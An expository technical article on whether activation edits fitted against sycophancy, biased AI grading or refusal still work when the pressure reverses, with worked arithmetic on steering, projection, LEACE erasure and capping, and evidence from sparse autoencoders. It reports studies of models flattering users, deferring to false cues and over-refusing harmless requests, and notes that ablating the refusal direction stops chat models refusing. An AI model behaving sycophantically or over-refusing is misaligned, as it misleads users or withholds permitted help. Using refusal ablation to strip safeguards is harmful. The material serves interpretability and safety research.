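# Are activation interventions sign-symmetric when the unwanted pressure reverses direction?

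## What would it mean for an activation edit to work in both directions?

An activation edit changes the numbers a language model computes as it processes text, without changing the model's trained weights. Researchers use these edits to weaken unwanted tendencies such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Many of these tendencies have an opposite that is also a fault. A model can agree or object too readily, mark work too high or too low, and comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Engineers usually fit an edit against only one fault of the pair, and most studies have only partly tested whether the edit also helps against the other.

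Suppose a user says that the Earth is flat, and an engineer finds an edit that makes the model less likely to agree. Another user then says that the Earth is round. If the edit removed only the model's deference to users, the model should still agree, because it would call the Earth round without any prompting. If the edit made "no" more likely than "yes" in general, the model will also agree less with the true claim. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, ran this comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and found that a standard edit against agreement also made the model less willing to affirm true statements like this one. Testing only the false claim would have missed the fault, since the unedited model hardly ever agreed that the Earth was flat. If a prompt instead pushed the model to object to everything, an edit that favors "no" would make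 the problem worse.

### Activations, directions and edits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector, or ordered list of numbers, for each token position, called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a model that interpretability researchers often use, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

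Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones. This is how an opinion near the start of a prompt reaches the last position, where the model begins its answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a user's opinion starts to affect the last position at around layer 12, while the model retrieves its answer only from layer 17 on. An edit can therefore act on the opinion before the model has an answer.

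An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and researchers look for tendencies as directions in that space. The usual method is difference in means. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes it as averaging the activations from prompts that show the behavior, averaging those from prompts that show its opposite, and subtracting one average from the other. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that no fixed shift brings the examples in one set closer, in average squared distance, to their partners in the other than this difference does. The proof covers only the examples in the two sets, so if they show undue agreement and its absence, it guarantees nothing about undue objection.

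The direction depends largely on which two sets the researcher compares. Buchan compared answers that agreed with answers that disagreed, so the result necessarily includes some plain yes-or-no signal. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, instead compared activations for the same question with and without a user's pushback. A pressure's displacement is the average change it causes in the activations, measured this way. Either result could be called "the sycophancy direction", but there is no reason to expect the two to be the same.

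Once engineers have found a direction, they can use it to edit activations in several ways. Steering adds a fixed vector, scaled by a coefficient, and so pushes every input the same way. Ablation removes an activation's component along the direction, which *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) defines as a projection onto the space at right angles to it. Erasure applies a fitted transformation that prevents a given class of classifier from predicting the concept from the activations. *Centered Ablation* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which steering with the refusal direction makes a chat model refuse, and ablating that direction stops it from refusing.

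### Three things that can reverse

A pressure is anything in the prompt or the training that pushes behavior one way for a reason that should not count, such as a user's preference. In a content reversal, the same kind of pressure favors the opposite claim. In a behavior reversal, the pressure pushes toward the opposite behavior. In a coefficient reversal, the prompt stays the same, and the engineer subtracts the steering vector instead of adding it.

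| | Content reversal | Behavior reversal | Coefficient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user prefers dogs instead of cats | A prompt pushes the model to dispute what the user says instead of endorsing it | Subtracting, instead of adding, a vector that raises agreement |
| Scoring | A note vouches for essay B instead of essay A | A note pushes the grader to mark too low instead of too high | Subtracting, instead of adding, a vector that raises scores |
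| Refusal | A user demands propaganda for one side in a war instead of the other | A prompt pushes the model to refuse harmless requests instead of granting harmful ones | Subtracting, instead of adding, a vector that induces refusal |

An edit fitted against one pressure is sign-symmetric if it removes the reversed pressure equally well without refitting. Reversing the edit's coefficient shows that a direction can both increase and decrease a behavior, but it cannot establish sign symmetry because the pressure itself is not reversed. Im and Li subtracted vectors for seven behaviors, including refusal, to see whether the model moved the other way, and *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a related method that turns sycophancy up and down with one control. Someone still has to choose the setting. If an engineer fixes it at "less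 agreement", the edit helps against flattery but does harm when a prompt pushes the model to quarrel, and that harm grows as the control becomes more effective.

An edit that works in both directions can also have a larger effect in one than in the other. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lowered the rate at which models followed misleading hints by up to 42 percentage points with one sign of the coefficient and raised it by at most 7 with the other. Headroom, the distance a behavior can still rise or fall before it reaches its limit, may explain part of this gap.

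Testing an edit on reversed content also doesn't show whether it works when the behavior reverses. The cat lover and the dog lover both want a "yes", so an edit that makes "yes" less likely can pass that test without being tried on a model under pressure to say "no". There is also direct evidence that different pressures can take separate routes through a model. The attention heads that Chen and colleagues found carry a user's stated opinion however the user phrases it. When the user only asks "Are you sure?", a distinct set of heads suppresses the model's correct answer. Both pressures push the model off a correct answer, but an edit to the heads for stated opinions would not target the second pressure. Since these two pressures take different routes, a pressure toward the opposite behavior can't be assumed to share a route with either.

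Success under behavior reversal also doesn't imply anything about the coefficient. An ablation might remove both excess agreement and excess objection, but it has no coefficient to flip. The refusal result, in which adding the direction induces refusal and ablating it removes refusal, is therefore not a coefficient reversal, although it looks like one.

Scoring needs extra care because one change to the prompt can reverse both a claim and the error it causes. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges a false note. According to one version, a domain expert had found that an AI agent's work left requirements unmet, and according to the other, that it met them all. Swapping the first note for the second reverses the claim and changes the error from too harsh to too lenient. The swap is a content reversal when testing an edit that targets deference to notes,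 but a behavior reversal when testing one that targets harshness.

### A signed axis or an unsigned habit

How to interpret much of the evidence depends on what a pressure does inside the model. It may move the activation along a signed axis, with more agreement (or a higher score) at one end and less at the other. Or it may switch on an unsigned habit, such as "defer to the cue", where a cue is any text that points to an answer without giving real evidence for it. The direction then comes from the answer the cue points to. The signed axis is like a stereo's balance knob, which moves the sound left or right, while the habit is like the volume knob, which can turn down whatever is playing.

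Suppose a grader's marks rise by one point under a flattering note and fall by one point under a hostile note. An edit along the score axis that lowers every mark by one point corrects the first error but doubles the second. An edit that stops the grader from deferring to notes corrects both, but it has not been shown to help a grader that is harsh for another reason, such as instructions that reward finding faults.

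Several studies suggest that models tend to follow a cue whether it is right or wrong. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied four kinds of misleading cue in multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggestion, a faked earlier answer from the model and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. In three models, resetting eight attention heads to the values they have without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads. In another model, Gemma-2-2b, they cut attention to the cue "I think the answer is X" to a tenth of its normal level. This removed 75% of the extra wrong answers that the cue caused when it named a wrong option, and 76% of the accuracy it added when it named the right one.

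Under content reversal, that is almost perfect sign symmetry. But the edit also hurts anyone whose hint was correct, so a sign-symmetric edit is not automatically a good one. The results were less balanced in a smaller run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 85% and 60% with 40 items per condition. Numerical anchoring seems to follow a similar pattern. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) found that irrelevant low and high numbers pull estimates in opposite directions through largely shared pathways.

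Models' deference to users may be part of a broader tendency. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy is ordinary updating on new information, with too much weight on the user's word. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Claude Opus 5, which looked less sycophantic, was also missing good corrections. In two open models, the mitigations they tried, including activation steering, reduced deference to both users and reliable sources, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.90.

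"One habit" is probably too simple an explanation. Ma and colleagues measured the angle between the displacement from bare insistence and the displacement from genuine evidence. The cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically around 0.6. The two directions therefore differ, but an edit along one will also disturb the other. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that caving and self-correction behave like one tendency to change the answer when a model cannot finish reasoning, and like separate tendencies when it can. Chen and colleagues, and Gupta, Zhang and Jin in most of their tests, read the model's answer without letting it reason first, so their evidence for an unsigned habit comes from the condition in which we would most expect to find one.

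The judges Brown and colleagues studied don't fit either picture neatly. A false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, and notes in both directions had an effect, as a habit of deference would predict. But on four of the five datasets, notes alleging failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes alleging success. Either a tendency to find fault, added to the deference, or weaker evidence for correct passing verdicts than for correct failing ones would produce that gap. The verdicts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

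The effect of an edit against deference under behavior reversal is harder to predict. A model must represent a user's opinion to contradict it, so blocking the opinion might also reduce disagreement in a contrarian model. But if the pressure to object comes from an instruction elsewhere in the prompt, the block might leave that pressure intact. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested their models under pressure to disagree.

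### The cost of testing one side

An engineer who measures only how often a model gives in to users will count stubbornness as success. This stubbornness can be severe after fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights rather than its activations. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models after fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy data, using questions the models had first answered wrongly. When a user tentatively offered the right answer, the models accepted it only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. Brown and colleagues found the same kind of problem in AI judges, where simple mitigations reduced the harm from false notes but also discarded corrections that would have helped.

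Prompts are easy to test in both directions. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures sycophancy as how much a model's agreement shifts between positive and negative pressure on the same content. On this measure, telling a model not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Asking it to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero across six models, without making them less responsive to genuine evidence.

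## What does each kind of edit do, on paper, when the pressure reverses?

The standard edits change an activation along one chosen direction, so we can work out what each does when the pressure reverses with simple arithmetic. If h is the activation and u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the activation's position along the direction is the dot product x = u·h, which we get by multiplying the matching entries of u and h and adding the results.

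Suppose an AI grader reads an essay with no note attached, and its activation is x = 2. Adding a flattering note moves the activation to 5, and adding a hostile note instead moves it to −1. In this example, the notes shift the activation by equal amounts in opposite directions along one line and change nothing else, which may not be true of real pressures. An edit that removed only the pressure would put all three prompts at 2, but the engineer designing the edit knows only about the flattering note.

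| Edit | New position | No note (2) | Flattering note (5) | Hostile note (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed −3 | x − 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| Project the direction out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to the neutral mean | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Subtract half of the input's own position | x/2 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Erase, fitted on equal numbers of neutral and flattered prompts | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Cap at 2 | the smaller of x and 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

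### Adding a fixed vector

Steering replaces h with h′ = h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α the coefficient. If v is the difference in means between flattered and neutral prompts, it equals 3u, and a coefficient of −1 subtracts it. Im and Li prove that this is the best constant shift from the flattered prompts to the neutral ones, and in this example it matches them exactly. But the same subtraction doubles the hostile note's error and moves the essay with no note to exactly where a hostile note used to put it.

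Choosing a different coefficient doesn't help. If the two pressures displace the activation by d and −d, and the edit adds c, the remaining errors are c + d and c − d. Their squares sum to 2d² + 2c², so the best fixed addition against an even mix of the two pressures is zero. The edit also leaves the distances between the three prompts' activations unchanged, so a classifier that could tell them apart before the edit can still do so if its threshold is shifted to match.

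The underlying problem is that addition applies the same shift wherever an input starts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) gives an example with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Without steering, the model gave career advice and refused to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Adding the refusal vector made it refuse both requests. Whether the model refused depended on where the prompt started as well as on the coefficient.

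Addition also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified model that steering with a small coefficient raises prediction error in proportion to the coefficient's square, whatever its sign. They found that prediction error follows the same U-shaped curve in real language models.

### Projecting out, and choosing where inputs land

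*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) defines ablation, or projecting a direction out, as h′ = h − (u·h)u, where u is the direction scaled to length 1. The edit subtracts 5 from the flattered prompt's component along u and adds 1 to the hostile prompt's, so both become zero. Applying it doesn't require knowing which way the pressure pushed.

However, the edit also sets the neutral prompt's activation to 0, two units below where it started. An engineer who tests only flattering notes would see the inflated marks disappear and might not notice that the grader has become harsh on every essay. If a mildly hostile note had lowered the activation from 2 to 1, the edit would lower it again to 0, further from neutral.

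Marshall and colleagues argue that zero is not a special default value. Most behaviors are normally present to some degree, and typical activations often lie far from the origin. When they projected the refusal direction out of Hermes Eagle, a recurrent model, the model produced nonsense. Moving the component along that direction to a reference value instead produced fluent text.

The layer can also affect how close zero is to a sensible midpoint. *Selective Steering* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped near zero in the early layers, lay on opposite sides of zero in the middle layers, and became less separated in the late layers. Even where zero falls between two groups, an unpressured prompt might not be at zero.

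Choosing where activations end up along u fixes this. If m is the average activation of a reference set, h′ = h − (u·h)u + (u·m)u moves every input to the reference set's position along u. With neutral prompts as the reference, all three essays end up at 2. This is the only edit in the table that removes both pressures without introducing a new lean.

Marshall and colleagues' affine concept editing adds an adjustable setting, α, to this formula. It uses examples without the behavior as the reference set, then adds α times the difference between the averages with and without the behavior. Setting α to 0 puts inputs at the average without the behavior, and setting it to 1 puts them at the average with it. In the botnet example, the model answered both requests at 0 and refused both at 1. Control was imperfect, though, and the model treated harmful and harmless prompts nearly alike only at about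 −0.5 and 1.5. The experiment shows that one setting can produce much the same behavior for inputs from both ends. It did not test behavior reversal, because refusing to build a botnet is correct and no undue pressure was involved.

When a pressure has two directions, the choice of reference set determines what a setting of 0 does. If the engineer builds the vector by comparing flattered prompts with hostile ones, the hostile prompts are the examples "without the behavior", so a setting of 0 fixes every essay at −1. The neutral position is at a setting of 0.5 only because the example places it exactly halfway between the two.

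### Scaling the edit to the input

A softer version of projection removes only part of the component. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, used h′ = h + λ(u·h)u to reduce gender bias, because an engineer may not know in advance which way an input leans. Setting λ to −1 gives ordinary projection, −0.5 halves each input's position along u, and −2 reflects it to the other side of zero. Changing λ from −1 to 1 doubles each input's original position, whereas reversing a steering vector pushes every input the opposite way.

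Cyberey and colleagues measured bias as the gap between a model's probabilities for female and male words. The root-mean-square gap across inputs fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, but only to 0.32 from the same starting value in Llama-3.1-8B. Some inputs leaned toward female words and others toward male words, which makes the experiment similar to a behavior reversal. But the researchers fitted the direction on both kinds of prompts, so they did not test whether an edit learned from one lean carries over to the other.

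A misplaced zero point can make such an edit less effective. In a later test, the researchers applied the vector to a task in which Qwen-1.8B filled in missing pronouns. Most inputs had positive positions, on the female side, even when the model favored male pronouns. The edit therefore under-corrected the male-leaning inputs, and strengthening it to λ = −1.5 did not fix this. Moving the zero point to the average activation of a third of the new task's examples helped. In the grading example, the same correction would halve each prompt's distance from 2 instead of from 0, giving 2, 3.5 and 0.5.

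### What LEACE guarantees

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, aims to hide a concept from linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *LEACE*, with a formula that needs only averages and covariances. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) write it in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, the edit is

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ).

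Here μ is the average of the activations in the fitting data, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how their coordinates vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P then keeps only the component along the direction that separates the classes, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling.

With two classes, the formula simplifies to

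h′ = h − [w·(h − μ)]δ,

where δ is the difference between the class averages and w = Σ^(−1)δ / (δ·Σ^(−1)δ). The edit always subtracts some multiple of δ, and w determines how much. Since w and δ usually point in different directions, this is an oblique projection instead of a right-angled one. Projecting out δ at right angles would also make the class averages equal, but LEACE does so with the smallest average squared change of any affine edit (one that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant).

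After the edit, the classes in the fitting data have the same average activation. Equivalently, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss, such as squared error or the log loss used to train most classifiers. The engineer estimates the averages from a sample, so the guarantee holds for that sample but may not hold for new prompts. Nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept, as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) stress in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Preventing this requires the edited activations to be statistically independent of the concept, which is a much stronger condition than equal averages.

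If the engineer fits LEACE on neutral and flattered prompts, the guarantee does not cover hostile ones. But the two-class formula still applies to them, and it turns a displacement d in the original activation into d − (w·d)δ. This is zero when d is any multiple of δ, including −δ, so the edit completely removes the hostile displacement if it lies on the same line as the flattering one. If the hostile note also moves the activation off that line, the edit leaves part of the displacement, and a linear classifier may still be able to detect it.

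The guarantee also doesn't ensure that essays land at the neutral value. LEACE keeps the overall average of the fitting data, which is 3.5 with equal numbers of neutral and flattered prompts. Every essay, including those with no note, then lands 1.5 units to the flattered side of neutral. With nine neutral prompts for each flattered one, essays would land at 2.3. The engineer can correct this by subtracting a constant afterward, which keeps the two classes' averages equal.

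Pooling flattering and hostile notes to cover both pressures can disable the edit. Suppose the classes are "note" and "no note", with as many hostile notes as flattering ones. The average position with a note is (5 − 1)/2 = 2, the same as without one. δ is then zero, so LEACE changes nothing, and its guarantee already holds. A classifier that measures distance from 2 would still identify every prompt with a note.

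Even a linear cutoff at x = 3 would detect the flattering notes and classify three quarters of the prompts correctly if half had notes. The guarantee allows this because accuracy is not a convex loss. He and colleagues make a related point about ranking, where some linear scores can remain informative after erasure. Treating flattering, hostile and absent notes as separate classes avoids this problem, because the eraser must then make all three averages equal, which it does by removing at most two directions.

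### Capping one side

A cap changes only activations beyond a threshold. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses one to keep chat models near their default persona. Its formula, h′ = h − min(u·h − τ, 0)u, raises an activation's component along u to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. Replacing "min" with "max" lowers components above τ to τ instead.

A ceiling at the neutral position corrects the flattered prompt and leaves the neutral and hostile prompts unchanged. It isn't sign-symmetric, because the hostile note keeps its full effect. But unlike a fixed addition, it doesn't make that effect worse, which is an advantage when the engineer knows about only one pressure. The threshold matters because a ceiling at 0 would make the grader harsh on essays with no note.

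A floor and a ceiling together cover both directions. If both are at 2, they have the same effect as setting every input to the neutral mean. A floor at 1 and a ceiling at 3 leave the prompts at 2, 3 and 1, which removes two thirds of each displacement and preserves small differences around neutral.

### What else lies along the direction

An activation's position along the direction may also carry information the model needs. Suppose a strong essay sits at 3 and a weak one at 1 with no notes attached. A fixed addition preserves the gap between them. Projection, setting to the neutral mean and erasure all remove it in this one-dimensional case, so the grader can no longer use this direction to tell the essays apart. A ceiling at 2 halves the gap by lowering the strong essay to 2.

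No edit that depends only on x can avoid this trade-off. A strong essay without a note and an average essay with a mildly flattering note may both have x = 3, and any such edit must give them the same new value. Telling them apart requires other information, such as a second direction or the activation for the same essay without the note.

A related conflict arises when the data used to fit an edit mix the pressure with something legitimate. He and colleagues studied medical images, where an edit has to hide a private attribute but keep the information needed for a diagnosis. They proved that if the attribute and the diagnosis are statistically associated, an edit cannot hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and among patients with the same diagnosis, unless it destroys the linear signal for the diagnosis. They tested this on chest X-rays, where chest tubes are associated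 with a collapsed lung. LEACE made the diagnosis harder to predict linearly, yet chest tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

The same could happen to the grader if flattering notes mostly accompany strong essays in the fitting data, because the difference in means would combine flattery with quality. Comparing each essay with and without a note, as in the definition of displacement, removes that confusion from the fit, but it doesn't protect genuine differences that lie along the resulting direction.

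The usual checks on a direction don't settle these questions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) treats adding the direction as a test of whether it is sufficient to produce a behavior, and projecting it out as evidence of whether it is necessary. A direction can pass both tests even if no one has measured what else the edit removes.

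### Why later layers can break the symmetry

An edit can treat both pressures alike at its own layer and still have unequal effects on the answer, because later layers normalize activations, roughly dividing each one by its overall size. Suppose the part of the grader's activation at right angles to u has length 4. Ignoring a constant factor, normalization turns position x into x/√(x² + 16). The neutral prompt ends up at 0.45, the flattered one at 0.78 and the hostile one at −0.24, so two displacements of equal size become a rise of 0.33 and a fall of 0.69. If an edit first halves both displacements around neutral, it removes 37% of the rise but 53% of the fall.

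Normalization can weaken an edit considerably in practice. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that steering Qwen2.5-Math-7B at layer 24 worked less well than steering at neighboring layers. Inserting the vector just after the next layer's normalization step restored most of the performance. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that very large coefficients make the output depend on the normalized steering vector instead of the prompt, and that the output approaches different limits for positive and negative coefficients.

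Any curvature in the later layers produces a similar asymmetry. For a small displacement d, the change in the model's output is approximately g·d + ½ d·Hd, where g is the slope of the output and H, the Hessian, describes how that slope changes. Replacing d with −d changes the sign of the first term but not the second. If the terms are 1 and 0.3, one pressure changes the output by 1.3 and its reverse changes it by −0.7.

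Curvature can be large enough to matter. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) estimated it for steering vectors in three open models, on tasks that included sycophancy and refusal. Only about 1% to 5% of a typical vector's squared length lay along the most sharply curved directions. Steering with that part alone moved 53% to 100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the model, task and layer. The researchers attribute this to later layers amplifying these directions differently for different inputs. They did not reverse the pressure, but their result shows that predictions based only on the edited layer can be very unreliable.

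The final conversion from scores to probabilities is also curved. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, the probability of the steered concept follows an S-shaped curve as the coefficient grows, and they found mostly the same shape in real models. Near either end of the curve, the probability has little room to move in one direction, so equal and opposite changes inside the model can change its answers by very different amounts. If a model agrees 95% of the time, raising the log odds of agreement by 1 increases that to 98%, while lowering them by 1 reduces it to 87%.

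Edits that send all three prompts to the same point avoid these distortions, at least in the simple example. If the edited activations are identical, the later layers must produce the same output, even if those layers are nonlinear. The shared point itself could still be skewed. And if the engineer edits only the last token position, later attention heads can copy the note's influence back in from earlier positions. Marshall and colleagues avoided this by editing every position at the output of one layer, so that no activation could bypass the edit. Even then, any effect of the note that lies off the edited direction still reaches the later layers.

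## Do models store opposites as two ends of one line?

In the grading example, the flattering and hostile notes were assumed to cause displacements d and −d along one axis, so an ablation fitted on either note removes both. A real model might instead use unrelated directions for the two pressures, at right angles to each other. An ablation fitted on the flattering note would then leave the hostile note's displacement unchanged.

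A mixture is also possible. Both notes show that somebody has an opinion about the essay, and they differ only in what that opinion is. The flattering note might then add c + u to the activation and the hostile note c − u, where c is a shared part that marks the presence of a pressure and u is a signed part that marks which way it pushes. (Here u can have any length.)

### What a shared part does to an edit

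The cosine between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For c + u and c − u, the dot product is |c|² − |u|², because the cross terms cancel. If c and u are perpendicular, both displacements have a squared length of |c|² + |u|², so the cosine between them is

(|c|² − |u|²) / (|c|² + |u|²).

Ablating the flattering note's direction removes the part of the hostile displacement that lies along it. The length of that part is the hostile displacement's length times the size of the cosine, so the ablation removes a fraction of the squared length equal to the cosine squared. If the shared part c has length 1 and the signed part u has length 2, the cosine is (1 − 4)/(1 + 4) = −0.6, and the ablation removes 36% of the squared length. At a cosine of −0.2 it removes 4%, even though the signed part is about 22% longer than the shared part.

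Squared length, however, is a poor guide to behavior. If k is the cosine between the flattering and hostile displacements, ablating the flattering direction turns the hostile displacement c − u into (1 − k)c − (1 + k)u. At k = −0.6, this is 1.6c − 0.4u, so the signed part u shrinks by 60% and the shared part c grows by 60%. If the marks depend only on the signed part, the edit works better on hostile notes than we would expect from the 36% drop in squared length.

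Suppose instead that the shared part is longer, with c at length 2 and u at length 1. The cosine is now +0.6, and the ablation again removes 36% of the squared length. This time the signed part grows by 60%, so an edit that corrects for flattery makes the grader more sensitive to hostility.

| Arrangement | Cosine | Squared length removed from the hostile displacement | Signed part afterward | Shared part afterward |
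|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signed axis (no shared part) | −1 | 100% | 0% | none |
| c of length 1, u of length 2 | −0.6 | 36% | 40% | 160% |
| c of length 1, u of length 1.22 | −0.2 | 4% | 80% | 120% |
| Unrelated directions (c and u equally long) | 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| c of length 2, u of length 1 | 0.6 | 36% | 160% | 40% |

The engineer can avoid much of this by comparing the flattered average with the hostile average instead of the neutral one. Subtracting the neutral average gives c + u, which mixes the two parts. Subtracting the hostile average gives (c + u) − (c − u) = 2u, so the shared part cancels. Ablating u then leaves both notes with the same displacement, c, so the edit treats the two pressures alike, although c might still shift every mark in one direction.

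Ablating c instead leaves the notes at u and −u. Since c is the same under both notes, it can't by itself push marks up in one case and down in the other. Removing it would help against both only if later layers use c to set how strongly u affects the marks. An unsigned habit of deferring to notes would look roughly like this inside the model.

Finding a c by subtraction doesn't prove that the model has such a switch, because we can split any two displacements a and b into a shared part c = (a + b)/2 and a signed part u = (a − b)/2. These parts are perpendicular whenever a and b are equally long. Even two unrelated directions have a shared part, and it is as long as the signed part. To show that a model registers pressure as such, researchers would need to find the same c under other kinds of pressure, or show that removing c changes behavior.

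### Opposite pairs in sparse autoencoders

Much of the evidence on how models store opposites comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and has a fixed direction. The encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder multiplies each latent's direction by that amount and adds up the results. Training favors accurate reconstructions that use few latents. In most versions a latent's activation can't be negative, so a latent can add its direction but never subtract it.

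A sparse autoencoder would need two latents with opposite directions to represent a signed axis. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many such pairs among dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. They scored each latent by comparing its encoder and decoder directions with those of every other latent and multiplying the two cosines. A score near 1 means the latent has an almost exactly opposite partner. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. This held for GPT-2 and Gemma models and for two types of autoencoder.

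To test whether these signals were artifacts of the autoencoder, the researchers removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's layer 25 activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder had far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the subspace of an equal number of rarely active latents did not cause this drop, so the signals come from the model itself.

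The splitting into pairs comes from the autoencoder. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derived the best nonnegative code for a single variable. The autoencoder measures activations from a baseline point, and each latent covers one ray from that point. When the penalty on activity is small, the best baseline is the variable's median. If the variable sits at its minimum more than half the time, the median is that minimum, and one latent covers all the other values. Otherwise, values fall on both sides of the baseline, and the best solution has two latents with opposite directions.

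Dorrell also trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a flat cross. Only four latents became active, one for each arm, so each of the cross's two lines used a pair of latents. One latent could represent a whole line if it could take negative values, and Sun and colleagues found that such pairs disappeared in an autoencoder that allowed this.

A pair of opposite autoencoder latents is weak evidence that a model represents two opposites. Some dense latents in Gemma 2 2B track how far a token is from the start of a paragraph. That distance has no natural opposite, but a nonnegative autoencoder would still split it into "more than the median" and "less than the median". The split point depends on the training text and need not match the unpressured state an engineer wants to restore.

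Sun and colleagues found that the less often a latent was active, the less likely it was to have an opposite partner. Dorrell's theory predicts an opposite pair even for a pressure that is usually absent but can push either way, because its median is zero, between its extremes. The shortage of pairs therefore suggests that most rare concepts in these models are one-sided, or that their opposites lie along other lines. Undue pressure from a user is probably rare in ordinary text, so it may follow the same pattern. This evidence is indirect, though, because an autoencoder can also split one end of a pair among several more specific latents, leaving the pair undetected.

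### Opposite directions without opposite meanings

Even when a model uses both ends of a line, the ends may not have fixed meanings. One pair of opposite latents in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B seemed to separate casino facts from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such lines track whichever topic is active. When they steered the model toward one of the latents, its text often moved toward the topic that latent had marked in that passage.

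An AI judge then decided which latent each continuation matched. The judge found 4.3% of cases for the casino pair unclear when it saw examples from the same text, but 71.1% when the examples came from other texts. An edit fitted to such a line in one conversation could therefore have an unrelated effect in the next. Another pair has a more stable meaning because its combined activation closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token.

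A model can also put unrelated features at opposite ends of a line to save space. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studies this in a toy network that had to represent 32 features with only 8 numbers. Features that rarely occur together can share a dimension with little interference by pointing in opposite directions. The network creates these opposite pairs itself, but the features are random inputs with no relation in meaning.

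Bal then trained autoencoders with nonnegative latents on the network's activations. In five of the opposite pairs, a latent lay along a feature's line but was never active when the feature was present. Setting that latent to zero had no effect, but Bal could still steer the feature using its direction.

Setting a nonnegative latent to zero removes only what that latent adds, so it works more like a one-sided cap than like projecting out a line. If flattery activates one latent and hostility activates its opposite, turning off the flattery latent leaves the effect of hostility in place, even if the two latents lie on exactly the same line.

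### Latents that can be negative

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that the usual nonnegativity constraint on autoencoder latents breaks concepts such as male and female, or positive and negative sentiment, into separate pieces. They built an autoencoder without this constraint, which keeps the latents with the largest activations, positive or negative, and preserves their signs. In one of their examples, a single latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in sentences that were otherwise identical.

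Zhu and colleagues then used different autoencoders to steer Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B toward refusing harmful requests, at two layers each. On HarmBench, a test of how models respond to such requests, signed latents beat the better of two nonnegative designs by 0.4 to 2.2 points, and they preserved slightly more general knowledge. Difference in means scored higher on HarmBench in three of the four comparisons. All these tests pushed toward safety, so they show that signed latents make good steering directions but don't show that the opposite push produces the opposite behavior.

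*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder whose latents can each be positive, negative or zero, so training determines whether a latent uses one sign or both. The share of latents that used both signs often enough to measure ranged from 3.9% to 76.7%, depending on the model, the autoencoder's size and where in the layer it was attached. One-sided and two-sided latents therefore occur in the same model.

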